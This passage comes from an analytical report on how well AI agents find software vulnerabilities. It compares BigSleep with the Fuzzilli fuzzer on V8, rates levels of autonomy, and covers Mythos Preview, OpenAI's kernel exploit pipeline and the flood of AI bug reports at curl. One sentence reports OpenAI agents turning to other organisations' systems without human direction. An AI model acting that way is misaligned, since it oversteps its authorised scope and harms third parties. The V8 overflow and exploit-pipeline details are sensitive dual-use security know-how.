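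Fuzzilli runs continuously on many machines, and the first of them usually pick up a code change within a few hours. Both tools send their test programs to ClusterFuzz, a Google system that sorts crashes and files reports in the tracker. The comparison is therefore better controlled than most, because both tools search the same new code over the same months and report their results in the same way.

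### Three counts of the same six months

Which tool comes out ahead depends on what counts as a bug:

| What Groß counted | Fuzzilli | BigSleep |
|---|---|---|
| All reports | 316 | 441 |
| Reports labelled as vulnerabilities | 178 | 95 |
| Vulnerabilities that led to a fix, without duplicates or intended behaviour | 37 | 45 |

BigSleep leads in total reports, partly because it initially found many problems in V8's configuration. In one case, a mechanism for blocking unsafe settings did not yet work properly. These were real bugs, but they had little effect on security. Most of them don't count as vulnerabilities, so Fuzzilli is well ahead when only vulnerabilities are counted.

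Fuzzilli's lead on the second count comes largely from reports of flaws that somebody was already fixing. ClusterFuzz detects duplicates by their *crash signature*, which it derives from the list of functions running when the engine crashed. One flaw can crash the engine in slightly different places, so it can produce several signatures and several reports.

Groß traces one such report, which ClusterFuzz filed on 11 May and assigned to an engineer. ClusterFuzz closed it later that day because the test program no longer caused a crash. An engineer had most likely fixed the same flaw under another report, but nobody marked this one as a duplicate, so removing marked duplicates would have left it in the count.

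Counting only reports marked "fixed" does not solve this, because automatic closures make that status unreliable. Groß therefore counted a report only if at least one change to V8's code mentioned it, and excluded reports marked as duplicates and those describing behaviour the developers had intended. By this definition, 21% of Fuzzilli's labelled vulnerabilities count, compared with 47% of BigSleep's.

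These percentages don't measure precision, because a duplicate crash still comes from a real flaw. Fuzzilli's reports may have been right far more often than 21% of the time. Duplicates also waste little effort when ClusterFuzz closes them before an engineer looks at them. An engineer could take much longer to reject a language model's mistaken theory about a piece of code, although BigSleep reduces that risk by writing a test program for each bug.

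Groß calls the final result roughly a tie. The totals differ by eight, and differences of about nine would be common if each total varied by chance like a count of independent events. The totals also don't account for how serious each vulnerability is.

### How much the two tools overlap

Two tools that find about the same number of flaws may be finding the same ones, which would make running both wasteful. Groß estimated the overlap in two ways. He looked in the tracker for flaws that both tools had reported and found an overlap of 25%. Experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023 then tested how much the two methods' findings could overlap in principle, and gave about 60%.

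The tracker tends to underestimate overlap between the tools, probably in part because flaws are fixed quickly. Suppose a programmer adds a flaw in the morning that both tools could find. Fuzzilli triggers it at noon, an engineer fixes it by evening, and BigSleep reviews the corrected code overnight, so the tracker lists Fuzzilli as the only finder. Duplicates with different crash signatures can also hide shared finds.

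Experiments on old vulnerabilities could be biased in the other direction, because a language model may remember published flaws from its training and do better on them than on new code. The two figures also describe different sets of flaws, so neither is simply a correction of the other.

The number of different flaws the two tools found is 45 + 37 minus the number they both found. The overlap percentage could be a share of all the different flaws, of BigSleep's or of Fuzzilli's, so the table shows the total for each case. The 60% rows assume that the experimental figure also applies to the 2026 flaws.

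| Overlap | As a share of | Found by both | BigSleep only | Fuzzilli only | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | All different flaws | 16 | 29 | 21 | 66 |
| 25% | BigSleep's 45 | 11 | 34 | 26 | 71 |
| 25% | Fuzzilli's 37 | 9 | 36 | 28 | 73 |
| 60% | All different flaws | 31 | 14 | 6 | 51 |
| 60% | BigSleep's 45 | 27 | 18 | 10 | 55 |
| 60% | Fuzzilli's 37 | 22 | 23 | 15 | 60 |

Dropping the fuzzer would have left six vulnerabilities for someone else to find even in the row least favourable to it, and 28 in the most favourable row. The total across both tools could be higher still, up to 82. When both tools report a flaw, engineers may mark the later report as a duplicate, and the flaw then appears in only one tool's final count. In that case, the 45 and the 37 would have few flaws in common.

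The overlap between the two tools' findings allows a rough estimate of recall, which nobody can measure directly in real software. If the two searches were independent, the share of Fuzzilli's flaws that BigSleep also found would equal BigSleep's recall. That share ranges from about 25% to 83%, depending on the row. Independence is doubtful, though, because both tools probably find the easier flaws first, which would make BigSleep's recall look higher than it is.

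Both estimates of overlap are well above the rate at which other people rediscover privately held, unknown vulnerabilities, which Lbath and colleagues cite as only about 5.7% a year. The difference isn't surprising, because two people hunting for flaws may never open the same file, whereas Google points both its tools at the same changes within about a day.

### Flaws that suit one method better

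Agents have an advantage with *logic bugs*, in which software breaks an unwritten rule about how it should work. Such bugs rarely cause the failures that automatic tools detect, according to Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026). A fuzzer could run the faulty code thousands of times without recording anything unusual.

A fuzzer may also be very unlikely to find the right input by chance. *Agentic Fuzzing* (Park and Yun, 2026) describes a vulnerability in V8 found by the paper's own agent system, AFuzz. One of V8's compilers stored the number of inputs to each operation in a field that could hold numbers only up to 65,535. The agent wrote a program with two jump tables, each with 33,000 entries, all leading to the same point. That point had 66,000 inputs, which the compiler recorded as 464. Later stages could then access memory outside the proper limits,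 much as the image library does when a picture is too large.

A single table would not have been enough, because V8 allows at most 65,520 entries per table. The developers had written a check for this kind of overflow, but it was not active in the version users run. Finding the flaw required noticing the limit and working out how to build a legitimate program that exceeded it.

AFuzz had started from an older flaw of the same kind in a different V8 compiler, where a function with tens of thousands of variables caused the overflow. The older test program was in JavaScript, while the new one used WebAssembly, another format that browsers can run. A fuzzer making random changes to the first program would have been very unlikely to produce the second. BigSleep had discovered the older flaw, but nobody noticed the related one until AFuzz found it, so agents can miss such connections too.

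AFuzz found 40 bugs in about a month on V8, or 37 excluding three duplicates. Google paid bounties for four of them, worth $35,000 in total. Park and Yun had collected 3,146 old bugs but had the budget to start from only about 750.

Fuzzers have an advantage in finding flaws that nobody would think to look for. An agent that reads code needs some idea of what might be wrong, but a just-in-time compiler can fail because several optimisations, each harmless alone, combine in a way its programmers never considered. A fuzzer can run into such a combination without knowing what to look for. This probably explains some of the vulnerabilities that only Fuzzilli found.

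The two methods also work together, as they did in DARPA's second contest. Some bugs depend on how the engine's memory has changed by the time it runs code it has run before, so a fuzzer that looks only for code that hasn't yet run can miss them. *State-Aware Fuzzing of JavaScript Engines with LLM-Guided Instrumentation* (2026) describes StateLens, a fuzzer that tracks these changes with a language model's help. StateLens found 68 bugs in six JavaScript engines, and at least 35 of the bugs affected security.

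Counts like Groß's will be harder to make as such hybrids spread, because a bug may no longer belong to either method.

### Where the people are

The tie is a strong result for narrow automation. Kapoor and Narayanan's point that fuzzers were superhuman long before language models dates from an earlier period, but in late 2026 one of the best fuzzers still found nearly as many vulnerabilities as Google's agent. Groß recommends that companies use both. However, BigSleep took only its first six months of automatic operation on V8 to match a tool that specialists had designed for this kind of program.

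No engineers took part in the search on Fuzzilli's side, so the comparison doesn't measure the gap between autonomous AI and a human-plus-tool team. An engineer could adjust the fuzzer to generate programs that use a feature newly added to V8, or study a harmless crash and look for a dangerous one nearby. Fuzzilli's 37 vulnerabilities are therefore better read as a minimum for what skilled people could find with it.

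Groß also did not measure the human work behind either tool. *Autonomous fuzzing process under LLM supervision* (2026), from Poland's national computer emergency team, CERT Polska, explains that fuzzing requires many hours of preparation before each run. CERT Polska is building a system in which a language model does this preparation. Specialists at Google had done much of it for Fuzzilli long before April, so six months of results make the tool look more independent of people than it is. People also had to build BigSleep and connect it to V8's reporting system.

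The number of fixes is also a poor measure of human effort. Chrome's developers use Google's Gemini models to find flaws, sort reports and write patches, according to Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026).

Groß gives no cost per bug. Google had put some effort into making ClusterFuzz efficient but had not done so for BigSleep, and it had not tuned either system to minimize the cost of finding bugs. For scale, *Look Here, Then Decide* (2026) puts the model fees for an OpenAI search that found 948 flaws in Linux at about $1.2 million, or roughly $1,270 per flaw. Linux is very different software from V8, and the fees exclude staff time, so this figure can't stand in for BigSleep's cost per bug.

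V8 is also an unusually good target for a fuzzer. It accepts almost any valid program as input, and specialists have built a fuzzer just for engines like it. The engineers with the image library would have to use a general-purpose fuzzer and write their own harness, while an agent could start reading the code immediately. An agent's lead could well be larger on that library, but Groß leaves other targets, fuzzers and agents to future work.

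## Searching audited code without human steps

Google's agent and its fuzzer performed about equally on recent changes to V8. Old code is a different test because specialists and fuzzers have already removed the flaws they could find. In 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and a group of agents at OpenAI found hundreds of flaws in such code, with little or no human help during the search.

### Rating how much people still do

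Lbath and colleagues, most of whom work at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Université Grenoble Alpes or the University of Maryland, rate AI systems by how much of a task they leave to a person. They borrowed the idea from the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars. The image library can illustrate each level:

| Level | What the system does | In the image library |
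|---|---|---|
| A0 | Nothing | Engineers search with a fuzzer and a static analyser |
| A1 | Advises a person, who performs every action | A model explains a function to an engineer |
| A2 | Carries out specific steps that a person sets | A model writes the harness an engineer asks for |
| A3 | Plans and runs the whole task, but needs a person to prepare the target or help when it gets stuck | An agent searches, and an engineer steps in when the library won't compile |
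| A4 | Completes the task on a given target without help | An agent receives the library and returns flaws with proof |
| A5 | Chooses its own targets, works on many over long periods and recovers from its own failures | An agent decides that the library is worth searching |

People working with a system at levels A1 to A3 are an assisted team, while levels A4 and A5 describe autonomous AI. Having a person check the results afterwards does not lower the level. Lbath and colleagues rate four tasks separately: finding flaws, proving they are real, writing patches and checking patches.

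A second scale measures correctness. At C0, most of a system's results are wrong, and its autonomy level does not count. At C1, most are right. At C2, or "expert", they are right as often as an expert's, or about nine times in ten if nobody has published an expert rate. C3 requires the same reliability on code that experts and fuzzers had already examined for years, and evidence that outsiders can check.

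"Expert" here refers only to precision. An agent that reported only two of the image library's ten flaws, with no false reports, would count as expert, even though the engineers found six. Lbath and colleagues chose precision because recall is hard to measure in real software. A precision of nine in ten may also be a lenient standard for some work, since 69 of the 71 reports from the professionals on the university network were valid.

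### From prescribed steps to unattended search

The highest ratings for finding flaws rose about one step at a time:

| Date | Rating | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | A2, C1 | Models write harnesses or draft fixes inside procedures that people designed |
| Later in 2024 | A3, C1 | Agents that plan the whole task find previously unknown flaws |
| May 2025 | A3, C2 | Maintainers confirm or fix 94% of the bugs reported by an agent called RepoAudit |
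| June 2025 | A4, C1 | Companies on HackerOne judge 72% of XBOW's reports genuine |
| August 2025 | A4, C2 | A system for Android apps has 97% of its reported flaws confirmed |
| May 2026 | A4, C3 | Mythos Preview reaches expert precision on code audited for years |
| July 2026 | A5, C1 | Agents find flaws in systems they chose themselves |

The June 2025 rating is less certain than it looks because XBOW's human reviewers contributed to the 72% along with the agent. The August result does not depend on XBOW, so the general timing would hold even if the June rating were lower.

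The last row describes agents that OpenAI was evaluating, which turned to other organisations' systems without human direction and found previously unknown flaws in them over days to weeks. METR and Hugging Face, one of the organisations affected, independently confirmed this. AI can therefore now choose targets too, although companies have good reason to keep that decision for themselves.

Open-weight models reached A4 with capable precision in April 2026 and with expert precision in October. In the October case, a published scaffold used DeepSeek V4 Pro to search one company's code, and 94.5% of its reports proved true. By then, about 14 months after the first system reached the same rating, unattended search had spread beyond the companies with the most expensive models.

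These dates mark when the first system reached each level, and many people were still working at lower ones. *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* describes how Heelan found an unknown flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, with OpenAI's o3 model. He used no scaffold and gave the model no tools, so it could examine only the code he sent it. He had been auditing that part of the kernel and already knew of other flaws there to test the model on. So an expert did much of the work that an agent at A4 has to do alone.

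AI agents also did much of the scoring for the survey. Lbath and colleagues collected about 53,000 sources, and agents running on Claude models read the most relevant ones and proposed ratings. Each rating needed a quotation, and a script checked that the quoted words appeared in the source. Two separate runs scored each of the 16 combinations of task and public availability. The runs agreed in 83% of comparisons on whether a system had reached a given level.

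Two authors then scored the most recent entry for each combination themselves and agreed with the agents on only 10 of the 16 autonomy levels. They wrote down the rules they had been applying and had the agents score everything again. When they reviewed the new results, they agreed with the highest level in 15 of the 16 combinations and with 107 of the 119 steps they kept.

The second comparison is weaker evidence than the first because the agents were following the authors' rules and the authors could see the answers they were checking. The first comparison suggests that a rating can easily move by a level depending on how someone reads the evidence, though the two authors agreed on 88% of the steps they both rated. They also had to assign the correctness category themselves for 25 steps with no published success rate. The dates are a reasonable guide to the order of events, but a difference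 of a month or two between systems means little.

### Mythos Preview

Anthropic reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview had found thousands of flaws of high or critical severity, almost always without human intervention. The company limited access to selected partners. Anthropic said that many of the flaws were ten or twenty years old and that the oldest had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years. OpenBSD is a hard target, and an earlier study cited by Lbath and colleagues found that its supply of new flaws had declined after years of audits.

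Independent firms later assessed 1,752 of the findings and confirmed 90.6% of them. Their assessment is much better evidence than a company's account of its own product, and it is the main reason for the C3 rating. However, the firms assessed only some of the thousands of findings that Anthropic reported. If they began with the most convincing ones, precision on the rest could be lower.

The search needed nobody while it ran, but checking its findings still took a lot of human work. At the half day per report assumed for the image library, 1,752 reports would take one person 876 working days, or nearly four years. Experienced assessors may be faster, especially if a report includes a program that triggers the flaw.

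Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, ran into the same problem on a smaller scale. He used Claude Code to find a flaw that had been in the Linux kernel's file-sharing code since March 2003, and told a security conference that he had never found one of that kind before. InfoQ (2026) reports five confirmed kernel flaws from his work. He had hundreds of other candidates that he had not had time to validate (mathewsachin, 2026), because the agent helped him find suspected flaws much faster than he could confirm them.

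The security researcher Thomas Ptacek, quoted in InfoQ, thinks triage should take less work with agents than with older tools. Fuzzers report crashes without context, and some crashes remain unresolved for months. An agent can suggest a cause for a crash, test it, and describe how an input reaches the faulty code.

People had other jobs in the Mythos work too. The A4 rating means people gave the model its targets. Anthropic's staff had to connect it to the software it would search, and maintainers had to decide what to do about each confirmed flaw. The search and the first judgement of whether a flaw was real no longer needed a person.

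### OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel

OpenAI's search in November 2026 automated more of the checking. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes a pipeline that looks for *local privilege escalation* flaws, which let someone with an ordinary account take full control of a machine. It has five stages:

1. Scout agents begin the search, presumably by picking out code that deserves a closer look.
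2. Analyst agents continue it, looking for specific flaws.
3. The pipeline validates the suspected flaws.
4. It assesses whether an attacker could use each one.
5. It writes a patch.

Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026) reports that, in one run, a pipeline of agents using GPT-6 Cyber, a model OpenAI built for security work, identified 1,724 flaws. The agents demonstrated full control of a test machine with 948 of them, and the pipeline wrote patches for those 948. They make up 55% of the total, but this share doesn't measure precision, because many of the other 776 may be real flaws that don't give an attacker full control.

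A demonstration of this kind almost removes the need for human triage. Ciocarlie, Grosse and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rising From the Ashes* that building a working attack is hard, but checking whether it succeeds is usually easy and leaves little room for doubt. OpenAI chose a target that suits such checks, since a program started by an ordinary user either gains full control or does not. A flaw that lets one customer see another's invoices has no such universal test, because someone first has to know who is allowed to see what.

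The run cost $1.2 million in model fees, or about $1,270 for each of the 948 flaws. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, gives about $1,280, a difference due to rounding. Counting all 1,724 flaws would lower the cost to about $700 each. These figures exclude the cost of the engineers who built the pipeline and of any earlier runs needed to get it working.

About 316 of the flaws, a third of the total, were already under public discussion, according to Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*. Somebody else had apparently noticed them, perhaps with a fuzzer or another model. If the remaining 632 were new, each cost about $1,900. Finding some of the 316 again may still have been useful, because a public crash report doesn't always show that a flaw is dangerous or include a patch.

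OpenAI's staff still chose to search Linux for a particular type of flaw, and they built the pipeline. The kernel's maintainers then had to judge the patches. Their approval is harder to automate because they will be responsible for the code afterwards. As with Mythos Preview, people's work moved to the beginning and end of the process.

### Where agents replaced an expert, and where they did not

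Company announcements rarely describe when an agent got stuck. Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues at Arizona State University, including one of the builders of Mechanical Phish, give a more detailed account in *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026). They report that agents running on general-purpose models can now do much of the work that used to need an expert.

The agents study the target, choose which parts and types of flaw to focus on, propose specific flaws and test each one. Verified flaws are then reported or repaired. Using this method with a fuzzer, the researchers found about 200 different crashes in the Linux kernel. More than 20 of the bugs have so far received numbers in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

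One of these flaws had been in the kernel for more than four years, although Google's fuzzer had searched the kernel continuously since 2016. It was a *race condition*, an error that appears only when two parts of a program run at the same time and interfere with each other. One part was sending network traffic through a group of linked devices. If another part added a device at the wrong moment, the first could keep using memory it had already released.

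The fuzzer had little chance of finding this error because it concentrates on inputs that reach new code. It could reach both parts of the kernel separately, but got no sign of progress until they happened to collide. Human review was limited because the kernel has more than 30 million lines of code and few experts check it for errors of this kind. An agent identified the related functions and set the fuzzer to concentrate on them, a decision that an engineer in a human-plus-tool team would normally make.

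The agent also did the triage without human help. The crash report showed where the kernel had failed but not why, and the crash was difficult to reproduce. The agent needed several hours and many failed attempts to find the cause and write a program that proved it, and the repair changed one line of code.

Proving that an attacker could use the flaw was harder. A protection in the kernel stopped each of the agent's attempts, and the agent made no progress for two days. A human expert then found a way around the protection using an unrelated part of the kernel, and later explained why some of the agent's other ideas could not work. The expert could rule out in advance ideas that the agent had rejected only after trying them. Bajaj and colleagues conclude that complex flaws in a well-protected kernel still require human expertise at critical steps.

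That conclusion is probably out of date for the strongest models. The researchers used Claude Opus 4.6 on Linux. When Anthropic tested the same model on known flaws in Firefox, it produced a working attack only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times in a repeat of the test. OpenAI's pipeline later completed this step for 948 kernel flaws, although some may have been easier than the race condition.

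Other examples from Arizona State involve problems that used to require an engineer's attention. To test one flaw in Apple's XNU kernel, an agent had to write a program that acted as the other side of a complicated network exchange. In another search, the researchers had forgotten to start the program that turns machine code into something easier to read, so the agent switched to a more basic tool and still found flaws. Arizona State's earlier system for DARPA could not even report such problems.

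### People who chose to stay involved

*From AI Agents to RCE* (Lair, 2026) describes how the French security company Quarkslab deliberately kept a researcher in charge when it used AI agents to search for flaws in FreeRDP, an open-source program for using one computer from another. The agents mapped the code, proposed places an attacker might enter, followed the connections between functions and wrote programs to test their ideas. The researcher checked each important step and decided which leads deserved more time. Together they found two flaws that an attacker could combine to run code on a user's computer.

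Lair involved a person mainly because a tool that makes every decision provides only a conclusion, which someone can check only by repeating the work. This concern applies less to OpenAI's search, because anyone can rerun a demonstration without following the agent's reasoning. It applies more when a company wants to know which parts of a program are safe, since an agent that found nothing may have searched badly.

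Staying involved also changes how the researcher spends the day. A specialist may read thousands of lines before noticing that a program checks a length in one place and uses it without checking in another. Lair wanted agents to do that reading so the researcher could concentrate on what looked suspicious. The result shows that an assisted team can find serious flaws, but Quarkslab did not report what the same agents would have found alone, so it is unclear how much the researcher's decisions added.

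Engineers can also use an agent to improve their narrow tools. Trail of Bits, for example, used GPT-5.5-Cyber to build a fuzzing laboratory with dozens of entry points. Engineers set the goals and refined the instructions, while the model chose where to extend the search and which weak candidates to drop. OpenAI says this took less than a day, while Trail of Bits estimated that it would have taken several weeks or more by hand. Nobody tested that estimate by building the same laboratory by hand. Even if it is several times too high, preparation takes up a large part of the time a human team with tools would spend on an unfamiliar target.

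### Does this beat people with tools?

People and fuzzers missed these flaws for years, which is the obvious argument for a positive gap. Ciocarlie and colleagues write that human expertise had still been the deciding factor in finding flaws in complex software, so the agents were succeeding where skilled people had mattered most.

But this argument compares the agents with people only on flaws that people had missed. Suppose the image library originally had 100 flaws, and engineers with fuzzers found and fixed 80 of them over ten years. An agent then finds 12 of the remaining 20. The engineers missed those 12, but they may still be better at finding flaws, because the agent might have found only 50 of the 100 if it had started with the original library. Engineers who searched after the agent might also find some of the eight flaws it missed.

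The comparison on V8 largely avoids this problem because both tools searched new changes, although the near tie may not hold for Linux. Still, part of the agents' apparent advantage on old code probably comes from searching it after other methods had already found the flaws those methods were suited to find.

The age of a flaw is also weak evidence of how hard anyone had looked for it. Carlini's flaw was in the kernel for 23 years, but a specialist may have spent only a few hours on that file, or none. One of the flaws from Arizona State was a reversed comparison in XNU, directly below a comment that described the correct behaviour. Bajaj and colleagues call it trivial to spot for someone who looks at that code and knows what to look for. The agent's advantage there was probably that it could examine far more functions than a person would have time to read.

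That is still a real advantage, and cost gives a rough idea of its size. At the $60 an hour often quoted for a penetration tester, the $1,270 that OpenAI paid per flaw would buy about 21 hours of work. To match that price, a team of humans with tools would have to find a kernel flaw, prove that it gave full control and write a patch within those hours. Even at 200 hours per flaw, near the bottom of DARPA's 2018 estimate, 948 flaws would cost the team about $11.4 million, so OpenAI's unreported costs would have to exceed $10 million to erase the difference.

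The estimate could be too favourable to the agents. Engineers now have better fuzzers than in 2018, and a team that had spent months learning the kernel would find its hundredth flaw much faster than its first. But kernel specialists usually cost more than $60 an hour, and there may not be enough of them to do the work at any price. Agents seem likely to cost less than engineers for this type of flaw, where a program can check each result automatically. The evidence is weaker for flaws that need a person to decide what the software should have done.

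Nobody has yet given experts with ordinary tools the same code, money and starting date as one of these systems. If maintainers repaired all 948 flaws, engineers with fuzzers could compete against a fresh group of agents to find the same type of flaw in the repaired kernel. This test would favour the engineers, because they would be looking for what an agent had missed, in the same way that earlier searches of old code favoured the agents. If the agents still found more for the same money, the order of the searches could no longer explain their lead.

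## Disclosure, repair and attack in the public records

Someone who finds a flaw in the image library can report it to the engineers or use it against the library's users. Agents that are good at finding flaws mainly help attackers if attackers can use new flaws before engineers repair them and users install the repair. Lbath and colleagues, whose ratings show when the agents improved, also looked for signs of this in public records. Their main source was the CVE list, a catalogue with a numbered record for each disclosed vulnerability.

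### More than twice as many flaws

The catalogue grew much faster in 2026 than in 2025:

| Measure | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities disclosed, January to October | 39,638 | 89,749 |
| Share rated high or critical | 46% | 56% (July to October) |
| Different finders credited, January to October | 3,987 | 10,326 |
| Share of credits that went to first-time finders | 51% | 70% |
| Records crediting an AI system | 268 | 2,290 (to October) |

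Disclosures continued to grow through the year, from 4,302 in January to 16,949 in October. Severe flaws at least ten years old appeared 6 to 11 times as often from July to October as in 2025. Most of that increase followed the overall growth in disclosures, but old flaws' share of the total also rose by 6 to 9 percentage points. Outside the Linux kernel, Lbath and colleagues could date only 2–3% of flaws, so the result on old flaws covers a small part of all software.

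Records crediting an AI system account for only about 4% of the increase, but agents' true share is probably much larger, because most records don't mention any tool. The count may also have risen because organisations are recording flaws that would previously have gone unrecorded. Six of the organisations that issue records produced two-thirds of the increase. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that one of them, the security company VulnCheck, had deliberately expanded this work.

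The source of the records is a better clue. Companies and projects issued 2.8 times as many records about their own software as a year earlier. Between 2019 and 2025, that number never grew by more than 30% in a year. Third parties, such as bug bounty programmes, issued only 1.6 times as many records as a year earlier. Owners already had access to their code, so something probably made it easier to search. Lbath and colleagues suggest that owners have gained the most from AI so far.

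Public records could not measure the gap between autonomous AI and people with narrow tools, even if every record named its tool. A credit to an AI system doesn't show whether the agent worked alone or an engineer directed it.

### A reporter's first vulnerability

In *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (2026), Greg Otto, a security reporter with no coding experience, describes using two free AI models to find and report his first vulnerability in six hours. The flaw was in WPIDE, an add-on used by more than 40,000 WordPress websites, and could let an attacker trick a logged-in administrator's browser into making unwanted changes. An outside organisation confirmed it within 24 hours.

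Google's Gemini suggested looking at file-handling add-ons and gave Otto terms to search for in the code. He followed its instructions before he understood the terms, so the model did much of the planning.

This is one success, and nobody knows how many beginners gave up after six hours. Otto also chose software that experts had probably examined much less closely than Linux. The 70% figure is broader evidence, but it covers only the 43% of 2026 records that name a finder. An experienced researcher using a new name would also count as a first-time finder.

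### The reports that reached curl

In *curl bug-bounty stats* (2024), Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer program curl, counted about six reports a month to the project from 2019 to October 2024. About 15% described vulnerabilities, 19% described ordinary bugs and 65% described neither.

By July 2025, curl was receiving about two security reports a week, and only about 5% of that year's reports had proved to be vulnerabilities. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), Stenberg classed about 20% of the reports as "AI slop". Some described functions that did not exist and crashes that never happened. He closed curl's bug bounty in February 2026.

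Report quality then improved quickly. By April, the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities had returned to 15–16%, according to daily.dev's summary of Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos*. In October, Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that invented reports had practically disappeared since the spring. Over the previous few months, curl had received hundreds of reports, all involving AI to some extent.

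Better reports created a different problem, because the maintainers could no longer dismiss them quickly. Each report took hours to days to handle, and better ones took longer, according to Stenberg's slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026). His weekly update of 24 October 2026 describes a week in October when about ten new reports arrived each day. At half a day each, ten reports would take five people a full day. The curl project responded by handling low- and medium-severity reports in public, where outsiders could help. Stenberg writes in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) that more than 90% of submissions in recent years had been below high severity.

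In November, Anthropic's scanning service for open-source projects sent curl 45 suspected vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts:

- Five were vulnerabilities, all of low severity.
- Thirty-six were ordinary bugs.
- Three were not bugs at all.
- One had the problem backwards, and its proposed change would have created the vulnerability it described.

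The scanner's precision was therefore 11% counting only vulnerabilities, but 91% counting every real fault. Curl had also recently raised its standard for calling something a vulnerability. The scanner was good at finding faults but poor at judging whether they affected security, so maintainers still had to make that judgment. Thirteen days after the email, 11 of the bugs still needed attention.

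Curl had a better experience with the security company Aisle, whose engineers spent about a year using AI tools on the code. They found 35 published vulnerabilities, more than any other group or individual, and wrote several dozen changes to curl themselves. In *A curl audit by Aisle*, Stenberg (2026) praises the accuracy of the findings and the skilled people behind them. This is a strong result for an assisted team, but comparing it with Anthropic's scanner would be unfair because the scanner searched the code after Aisle had removed many of the flaws.

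### Reports that nobody fixes

The way a report reaches the owner of the code seems to matter beyond curl. Lbath and colleagues compared the share of reports that owners had fixed:

| How reports arrived | Programme | Reports | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the owner's normal process | OSS-Fuzz, within 90 days | 23,907 | 71% |
| After careful selection | Big Sleep | 87 | 94% |
| After careful selection | Project Zero, 2019–2021 | 376 | 93% |
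| After careful selection | FuzzingBrain | 62 | 58% |
| In bulk | syzbot, within 90 days | 8,387 | 26% |
| In bulk | Anthropic, after review by a security firm | 1,871 | 25% |
| In bulk | Patch the Planet | 2,118 | 24% |
| In bulk | XBOW on HackerOne | 1,060 | 12% |
| In bulk | Anthropic, sent directly | 3,216 | 5% |

The pattern appeared before language models, with OSS-Fuzz and syzbot, which report crashes found by fuzzers. Owners fixed most of the bugs reported by OSS-Fuzz, which is part of their normal work, but only about a quarter of those reported by syzbot.

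The cost of checking reports is a plausible reason for much of the difference. One of Stenberg's slides quotes Contrast Security's example of an AI scan that cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At 30 minutes each, checking them would cost $128,000 in engineers' time. The figures don't prove that sending fewer, better-checked reports would get more flaws fixed, though. Many of Anthropic's reports were only months old, while owners had had years to deal with Project Zero's, and reports sent in bulk may also describe less serious flaws.

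Including a good patch with a report could help get a flaw fixed. Maintainers merged 69% of the patches from Patch the Planet but had fixed only 24% of the flaws it reported. However, the flaws that come with patches may be the easiest to fix.

A delay of months after a flaw is reported is more dangerous if other people can find the same flaw with similar tools. In October 2026, three parties reported the same flaw in the programming language PHP within six weeks, and attackers tried to use it before its details were due to be published. Linux maintainers now ask finders to treat any bug found with a language model as already public.

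### Why repair times look unchanged

The Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' reports of flaws to software companies, gives the companies 120 days to release a fix. In a sample of 1,417 of its cases, the median time to a fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. By this measure, companies were fixing flaws no more slowly than before the surge.

The median could miss a growing backlog because it includes only flaws that companies have fixed. Suppose a company receives 60 reports and fixes 50 of the flaws in 100 days each. The next year it receives 300 and again fixes 50 in 100 days each. The median is still 100 days, but unfixed flaws have risen from 10 to 260. The median may also stay steady because companies plan their work around the deadline. In the latest quarter it rose to 148 days, but that figure is based on only 28 fixed cases.

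Chrome's record is more encouraging. Its developers fixed flaws reported by outsiders in a median of 44 days in 2025 and 36 to 45 days in 2026. They took only 16 to 26 days when a report credited an AI system, perhaps because those reports had better evidence or described simpler flaws. Mozilla, Google and Microsoft have also shipped many times more fixes after searching their own code with AI. Companies with staff to make repairs seem to cope better than volunteers who receive reports in bulk.

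### Measuring the time to an attack

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, lists a flaw once it has reliable evidence that someone has used it in an attack. Lbath and colleagues examined flaws listed within 90 days of their CVE record. Each year since 2022, CISA has taken a median of two to five days after the record appeared to list them, and 24–30% of each year's flaws were listed on or before the day of their CVE record. The 2026 data end in mid-July and so exclude the busiest months for disclosure.

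Mandiant, a Google company that investigates break-ins, reports a much more worrying trend. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates that the mean time to exploit a flaw was −7 days in 2025, meaning that attacks began on average a week before the patch came out. The mean was 63 days in 2018 and −1 day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. It had already fallen to 5 days by 2023, before language models were finding flaws in real software, so AI can't explain most of the fall.

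Mandiant's mean and the median from CISA's list can both be right. Suppose attackers exploit five flaws three days after their patches and a sixth 57 days before its patch. The mean is −7 days, but the median is 3 days. Mandiant also counts from the patch, while the figures from CISA's list are counted from the CVE record.

VulnCheck's list of attacked flaws gives mixed results. In the first half of 2026, attackers had used 23.4% of the newly listed flaws on or before the day of their CVE record, down from 28.9% in 2025. But the median time from record to attack fell from 120 days to 80, Garrity reports. This median is much longer than the one from CISA's list because VulnCheck includes older flaws that attackers have only just started using. About 200 flaws were attacked within 31 days of their record, in line with 2024 and 2025, so the lower median seems to come from flaws attacked one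 to several months after disclosure.

Garrity also found that attackers had used 14 of 1,061 vulnerabilities credited to AI-assisted discovery, or 1.3%, close to the rate for all flaws. This suggests that flaws reported by AI users are not unusually dangerous. The figure is weak evidence of how attackers themselves use AI, because an attacker who finds a flaw with an agent has no reason to report it.

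### Two explanations, and the attacks of 2026

Lbath and colleagues offer two explanations for the steady attack times, but the records can't show which is right. Defenders may have dealt with more flaws, and more severe ones, without slowing down. Alternatively, attackers may not yet use agents widely, or may use them in ways that lists of attacked flaws don't capture.

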